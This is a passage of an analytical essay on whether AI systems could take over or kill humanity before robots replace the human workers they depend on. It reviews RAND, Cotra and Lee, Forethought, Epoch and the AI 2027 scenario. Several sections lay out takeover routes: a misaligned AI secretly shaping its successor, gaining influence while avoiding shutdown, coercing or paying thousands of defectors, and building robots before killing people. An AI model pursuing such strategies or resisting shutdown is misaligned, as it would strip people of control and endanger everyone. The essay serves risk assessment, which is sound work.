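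### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND began with the hypothesis that it would find no conclusive extinction scenario, which a single convincing one would have disproved. For each of three dangers, the team asked what it would physically take to kill everyone and what an AI system would need to be able to do to cause that.

The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive.

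RAND researchers could not rule out extinction through disease, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Many communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to reach them after most of the people who maintained its equipment had died. By then, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025).

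The third danger was deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The team concluded that this could make the Earth uninhabitable, so it was a possible counterexample to the hypothesis. But they were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. Somebody would have to make the gases on a very large scale, in factories that need workers, and hide the purpose from everyone else.

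RAND's team thought an AI system would need four capabilities to kill everyone, including the ability to operate without human maintainers. AI Impacts worries about what would happen to the system after everyone had died. RAND's team thought the problem could arise earlier, because a system that still relied on people might stop working before it had killed them all.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that a system far more intelligent than RAND's researchers might not limit itself to the three dangers they chose. This is a fair objection to RAND's confidence, although it can't identify the other dangers. The critique's main argument is that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that had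 gained control in this way could then take as long as it needed to achieve any other goal, including human extinction.

RAND asked only about extinction, so the Rotterdam example doesn't refute its findings, but the example does suggest a way around the maintenance problem. A system that already ruled could have people build the robots that would later replace them, and it wouldn't need to kill anyone until the robots worked. The system could therefore be in charge before robotics had advanced enough to make extinction possible.

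### When AI might manage without people

Cotra calls the point at which this dependence ends "self-sufficient AI". Under her strict definition, the AI systems would have to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. At first they might do this by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine materials, make chips and build power stations, and find substitutes whenever a resource ran out. They might also have to protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can damage power grids.

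This milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. A system might be capable of maintaining a power grid with robots, but if people still did that work and few robots were available, the system could stop running after those people died. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed.

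Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire a person to do the rest, and then expand production. They agree that rapid growth in humanoid robots would be evidence for Cotra's forecast. Lee regards these robots as the early warning sign, because only a machine that can do a person's whole job would replace the last person. Cotra thinks specialised robots could do much of the work first, though she accepts that something more general might have to finish it.

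### From tens of millions to thousands

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running, and Lee agreed without elaborating. Whether the guess is right depends on who is counted. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the same share of the electricity workforce would be only about 340,000 people. But a data centre needs the whole crew that repairs its transmission line, even though that crew also serves every town along the way. If one counts everybody whose absence would eventually stop AI systems from running, along with the farmers and doctors who keep those people alive, tens of millions may even be too low.

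An AI system that no longer cared about towns could manage with fewer workers than today's economy employs. It could give up most of the grid, make one type of chip instead of thousands, and keep only the mines and factories it needed. Nobody has estimated how small this economy could be.

Suppose AI systems depend on the work of 30 million people today. Automating 99% of that work would leave 300,000 people, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. But if the AI industry grew a hundredfold while it automated the first 99%, it would still need 30 million people. Lee expects roughly this outcome. Because growth can offset automation, the share of work that robots do is a poor guide to how many people AI still needs.

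Cotra and Lee discussed what would happen if the number of people needed fell to thousands. Cotra thinks a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would become very important to the risk of a takeover. An AI system cannot secretly employ 30 million people, and it could hardly imprison them without an army. But 5,000 people could live in one guarded town. They would be about one in 1.6 million of the world's population, so the system could look for volunteers among people with unusual beliefs or large debts. Paying each of them $200,000 a year would cost $1 billion, much less than a large data centre costs.

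The volunteers would also need the right skills. It would be fairly easy to find 5,000 people who could follow instructions, but not 5,000 experts in lithography and high-voltage equipment.

Lee doubts that thousands of people could be enough, because a person in a guarded town in Nevada can't free a stuck part at a mine in Chile. He does not know whether the number needed would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. His objection would weaken if AI systems could move the work closer together, or if they could send a person wherever a robot got stuck, since a mine that needed one visit a month would not need a resident crew.

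### What dependence deters

In her post, Cotra ties self-sufficiency to human extinction, not to takeover in general. She allows that AI systems might rule securely while people still did essential physical work for them, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She adds that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need.

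Dependence gives an AI system a reason not to kill the people it needs, but it may have no reason to spare everyone else. Thirty million people are less than 0.4% of the world's population. The system would have to be careful, though, because nobody has a list of the people it needs, and the death of an apparently unimportant supplier might stop a chip factory a year later. The workers would also probably work badly, or not at all, if the system had killed their families. It would therefore have reason to keep far more people alive than the bare minimum, at least until it understood its supply chain better than anyone does today.

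An AI's dependence on human workers also gives people a way to resist it, but how well this works varies with circumstances. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupiers, who had relied on Dutch workers for four years. The Germans brought in their own railway staff to run the trains they needed most, and for weeks blocked food shipments to the cities in the west, which the workers had no way to replace. The famine that followed killed around 20,000 people. An AI ruler with a modest number of robots might be able to withstand a strike in a similar way long before it was self-sufficient.

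Some people therefore want to preserve this dependence. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and suggests that humanity might delay them to keep its bargaining power. He estimates that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, or much less with human help. The estimate deserves little weight because it comes from asking chatbots in 2024 to rate how hard each technology would be. He also warns, more usefully, that an AI system that wanted to survive might treat the delay as a hostile act, which could create the conflict the policy was supposed to prevent.

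Lee took a related position before his debate with Cotra. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he said that the right response to the danger was to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, though he wasn't sure people would have the discipline to do it. One reader proposed banning robots with human dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to require an operator on site, who might supervise up to ten repair robots. The first reader answered that such a rule would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a robot has capable hands but cannot easily tell whether it has a hidden wireless connection. The reader admitted that a ban would have a huge economic cost and that any country that ignored it would gain a large advantage.

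## How quickly AI could replace that work with robots

If AI systems could do robotics research, they might soon design robots good enough to replace the people who keep the AI systems running. They would then need to get enough of those robots, and Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, has tried to estimate how long that would take. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They call the essay a rough research note and have limited confidence in its conclusions.

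Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop to begin after AI has started to speed up its own development, and to run more slowly at first, partly because robots take longer to make than copies of software. They also think robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, while AI algorithms take a year or less. So there could be a period when AI is excellent at designing robots but still has very few.

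### From directed workers to robot factories

Physical output could rise before the robots are available. AI systems could direct manual workers in real time, much as in Cotra's example of cameras and earpieces, reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. They also expect twice as many people to do manual work, because AI would have taken the office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output to 12 times today's level, which they round to about 10.

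They base the tenfold estimate on existing differences in productivity. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But these gains overlap, since some firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. Other firms have better machines, which advice cannot supply. Doubling the number of workers also does little for a production line that already runs at full speed. Tenfold therefore looks more like a ceiling than a best guess. The gain would also happen only once, and people would still be doing the work.

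Growth could continue after that only if machines replaced people. In the next stage, robots would take over one manual task after another until they could do all of them, including making more robots. A network of factories would make the robots, their parts and the machines that produce those parts, rather than each robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because today's equipment is designed for human workers, but more specialised machines would probably replace them.

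The last stage Davidson and Hadshar describe involves very small machines, which could multiply faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could double. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but people can't instruct them to build other things, such as lorries, a limitation Davidson and Hadshar partly acknowledge.

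### Two estimates of the doubling time

The *robot doubling time* is the time it takes for the world's stock of robots and similar machines to double. The most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the doubling time could fall to about one year with today's physical technology, once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

One way to estimate the speed is to compare the value of what factories produce each year with the value of the factories themselves. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year can produce its own replacement in a year. The essay puts US manufacturing output in 2022 at $2.6 billion and physical capital at $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official statistics, lists fixed assets of $5.464 trillion for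 that year. Commerce Department data in Opportimes (2026) put value added (output minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) at $2.65 trillion. Thomas's *U.S. Production* gives a similar figure of $2.9 trillion for 2025.

The misprint doesn't change the result, because it affects both numbers equally. Dividing $5.46 trillion by $2.65 trillion gives a doubling time of just over two years. (The essay's summary table prints the division upside down, but the calculation itself is the right way round.)

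Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. They ignore labour costs, which are about half of the total, because they think the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh them. They also assume that AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. The one-year estimate therefore depends on AI running factories at least twice as well as people do. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that a self-copying economy would need. These usually require more capital for each dollar of output than factories do, so including them would lengthen the doubling time.

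The other method asks how soon a robot could pay for itself:

1. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year.
3. A humanoid costs about $100,000 to make, so it would earn back its cost in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short a time for the number of robots to double. A robot's price today covers only a small share of its factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over many years. Doubling the number of robots every few months would require building new factories within weeks, at enormous cost. They therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They trust this method less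 than the other.

The result depends heavily on how much work a robot can do. A robot that worked only eight hours a day, at the same pace, would need 15 months to earn back its cost. Robots also wear out, and neither method subtracts the ones that do. If the stock would double every year with robots that lasted forever, doubling would take about 17 months with robots that lasted five years on average, and about three and a half years with robots that lasted two. If the average life were below about a year and a half, the stock would shrink.

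Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. Two years seems a safer starting point than one, since it needs no assumption about how well AI would run a factory.

### A thousandfold increase

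A thousandfold increase in today's stock of industrial robots would bring it to 4.7 billion, more than the number of workers in the world. That would take about ten doublings. The stock has recently doubled every six years, and at that pace the increase would take about 60 years. If the stock doubled every year, it would take about ten.

Growth would probably speed up, because industries learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves.

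Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three take three years, the next three 1.5 years and the next three nine months. The tenth takes about six weeks, for a total of 5.4 years. Other assumptions give quite different totals:

| Doubling time at the start | How it changes | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Stays the same | 60 years |
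| 2 years | Stays the same | 20 years |
| 2 years | Halves after every three doublings | 10.8 years |
| 1 year | Stays the same | 10 years |
| 1 year | Halves after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| 1 year | Halves after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| 1 year | Halves after every doubling | 2 years |

The later doublings are the least certain. Davidson and Hadshar extend the trend until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would be enough for 100 trillion humanoids, or more than 12,000 for each person alive, and by then the number of robots could be doubling every few hours. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version, *The industrial explosion*, objected that a solar-powered factory couldn't collect enough energy to copy itself that quickly. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. This delay would hardly matter while robots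 used a small share of the existing electricity supply, but it could slow their growth a great deal once they needed new power stations.

Another reader pointed out that learning rates from human industry might not apply to a superintelligence, which could learn more from each robot it built. This might only produce a one-time gain. If an AI system learned ten times as much from every robot, it would reach a given cost after building a tenth as many, but each further halving of the cost would still take about three doublings of the total number built.

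### Factories and scarce parts

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what today's manufacturers could build. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

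They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, and that demand for them becomes practically unlimited. Production could not rise sharply right away. Even a rushed effort to build a new factory would take six to nine months in China, and building one in a Western country usually takes two years or more. Converting a Western car plant could take six to ten months. Tesla's Shanghai factory started trial production eight months after construction began, so the Chinese figure is realistic for a company with plenty of money and a helpful government.

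The scarcest parts are *reducers*, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A simple humanoid needs about six of one type, and manufacturers make about three million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need more than three times as many reducers in total. But suppliers can make more, because reducers only have to be precise to within micrometres, which is much less precise than chips, and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could increase production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

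They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, not counting the people who make the parts.

Past emergencies also suggest that industry can expand quickly, within limits. US fighter plane production was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year once it began. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government spending. Across the most comparable cases, an emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

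These estimates can be combined with Forethought's. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, manufacturers would have made 100 million humanoids by about the end of 2033 or 2034, and a billion by early 2037 or 2038. Reaching 100 million would therefore take six or seven years from the breakthrough, and reaching a billion would take nine or ten, near the fast end of Lee's forecast. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so AI could shorten these times. Frequent breakdowns would lengthen them.

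The number of humanoids could also grow much faster than the economy that supports them. Raising production from 16,000 a year to 5 or 10 million a year by the end of 2030 would mean doubling it about every seven months. This is possible because the makers can buy steel, motors and electricity from existing industries that people still run. A world with 100 million humanoids might still depend on human miners and power-line crews. Forethought's longer doubling time is the better guide to when AI could do without those workers, because it covers all the machinery together.

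### Experiments and recorded work

An AI system couldn't work out how a new part will wear by reasoning alone. It could simulate a robot's elbow, test it at high speed and heat it to make it age faster, but it would still have to build the elbow and see whether the tests predicted real failures. A thousand robots working for a month would accumulate more than 80 robot-years of experience, but none would have run long enough to show a fault that first appears after three years. Rapid growth would make this worse. If the number of robots doubled every year, seven-eighths of them would be less than three years old, so most could share a flaw that nobody had yet seen.

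The need for experiments slows progress even in forecasts of very rapid AI development. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but they speed up progress in AI algorithms only about 50-fold because they run short of computing power for experiments. Experiments with robots also need machines, materials and time. More robots would allow more experiments, so this limit would loosen as the number of robots grew.

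Another limit is the lack of recordings of physical work, which companies are already trying to fix. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical tasks and has three frontier AI labs among its customers. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are recruiting large numbers of people for similar work, sometimes using motion sensors and head-mounted cameras.

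Some of the people making these recordings don't know what they are for. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in southern India for $90 a month. Managers had told her three times to wear a camera, but she learned only from the reporter that the footage would train robots to do her job.

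Such recordings could capture some of the tacit knowledge that has protected workers. They are most useful for common jobs like packing, where thousands of people repeat similar movements. But they leave out touch, and a month of filming may miss a repair that somebody makes once every five years. An AI system would need to make such rare repairs to keep a chip factory running.

### AI 2027: influence first, robots later

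In *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, rather than trying to escape from the company that built it. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 advises senior officials and company leaders, who come to rely on it because its advice is excellent. Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still be able to "pull the plug", so it builds influence through ordinary lobbying. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and there has been no large build-up of robots by then.

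Lifland explained this order in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). An escaped system would lose access to most of the world's AI chips, which belong to the leading companies, and might alert everybody to the danger. A system that stays keeps its access to the chips and can influence powerful people. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this works less well if several companies have similar systems. Lifland wasn't sure, since the government might end up trusting only one of them.

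In the scenario, the robots come in 2028 and 2029. At first the AI directs people to build things, including robots. Those robots then build factories that make more robots. The United States and China both set aside zones where the robot economy can expand freely, because each fears falling behind. In 2030 the AI systems kill most or all of humanity. Filan asked why the systems wait more than two years after people have lost control. Lifland answered that they lose almost nothing by waiting and want to be extremely confident that they can survive alone. Weak robotics delays the killing in the scenario but doesn't prevent the takeover. Lifland himself thinks it less than 50% likely that misaligned AI would kill everyone.

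In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of the scenario, distinguishes two kinds of delay. A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, while factory construction and regulation could slow automation. If both kinds of delay are serious, AI and industry improve together over decades. *AI 2027* assumes that AI overcomes the limits on its own progress first, so in the scenario it can run the government before it can repair a power line.

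The scenario's dates have changed several times. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when it came out. By the time of the podcast recording he had moved it to 2030, and Lifland's was 2035 or perhaps 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again. These revisions are about software and give little indication of how fast robots would multiply, which Lifland calls hard to predict.

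### Turchin's route through one country

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, describes a different route in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He assumes that nobody can build a vastly superhuman AI or molecular machines. In his scenario, a less capable system takes over a single country, perhaps as the secret adviser of an elected politician or a dictator, builds robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world. Turchin thinks that building the robots might take around a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty.

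A year looks far too short for AI to replace human work with robots. Turchin says the robot economy would need to become about as large as today's world economy. A country with a tenth of world output would need more than three doublings to get there, which would take over three years at Forethought's pace of one doubling a year. To get there in one year, its output would have to double about every 15 weeks from the start. Turchin suggests that a secret adviser would suit a state like North Korea, but a country with a thousandth of world output would need ten doublings.

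Turchin admits that hiding all this could be difficult, and he expects the system to build underground, where it could not use sunlight. An economy of that size would also give off enormous amounts of heat and would have to import machines and materials until it could make its own. Foreign governments could attack while the system was still weak. He adds that other AI systems might use the delay to take over other countries, so the first might face rivals of equal strength.

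### Would anybody object?

A build-up like this would be hard to miss, but the AI system might not need to hide it, just as it would not need to hide learning to run a chip factory. People might well welcome the robots, although Turchin assumes secrecy because nobody would welcome an AI takeover. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap physical labour from robots to relieve hunger and disease and give everyone comforts that only the very rich have now. Such labour would also help governments make weapons.

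Competition between countries would make it harder for any of them to stop. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether authoritarian states might have an advantage. A country that started with a quarter of the world's industry and doubled it every year would produce more than all the others combined within two years if they did not grow. A government that paused because it distrusted its AI would have to risk being outgrown or persuade its rivals to pause too.

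*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, recommends something like the second course. Under its plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a footnote quoted by one reader, the plan includes "severe limits on AI progress and robot production". Governments could probably check limits on robots, because large factories are easier to inspect than software. The limits are still generous, since world output in the plan grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months.

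People could stop the expansion while it still needed their labour. But their main reason to stop it would be evidence about the AI system's aims, which they couldn't get by counting factories.

### Molecular machines

Molecular nanotechnology might be a much faster route that avoids the need for ordinary robots. It would use tiny machines that assemble materials atom by atom and copy themselves. Turchin explains that Yudkowsky's account of extinction relies on this technology because the machines could multiply unnoticed, work without people and act everywhere at once. People would see ordinary robot factories, by contrast, and could attack them before they were finished. In Turchin's account, the machines might also provide computing power, so the AI system would no longer depend on a few vulnerable data centres.

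Living cells contain molecular machinery that can copy itself, but this doesn't prove that anyone can build machines that work the same way and make whatever their designer wants. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Nanosystems* (1992) that physics allows this. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that the machine's "fingers" would be too thick to handle individual atoms in such a small space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that cells already build complicated molecules without them. Smalley answered that cells do their chemistry in water, which greatly limits the materials they can make.

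In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines would be, and it called for experiments. AI has become much better at designing proteins since then, but a useful protein is still far from a general-purpose factory. Turchin notes that many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are each unlikely, and find a scenario that needs both even less convincing. But the two are linked, because a superintelligence might solve problems that human chemists have been unable to solve.

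Davidson and Hadshar place very small machines at the end of the industrial explosion, after robots have expanded the economy, while Yudkowsky's scenario requires them near the beginning. The timing depends largely on how many experiments it would take to build the first working machine. If a superintelligence could get most of the design right by calculation, one laboratory and a few human assistants might be enough, and a shortage of robots would offer little protection. If it had to build and test thousands of designs that failed, it would need far more equipment, and people would have more time to notice what it was doing.
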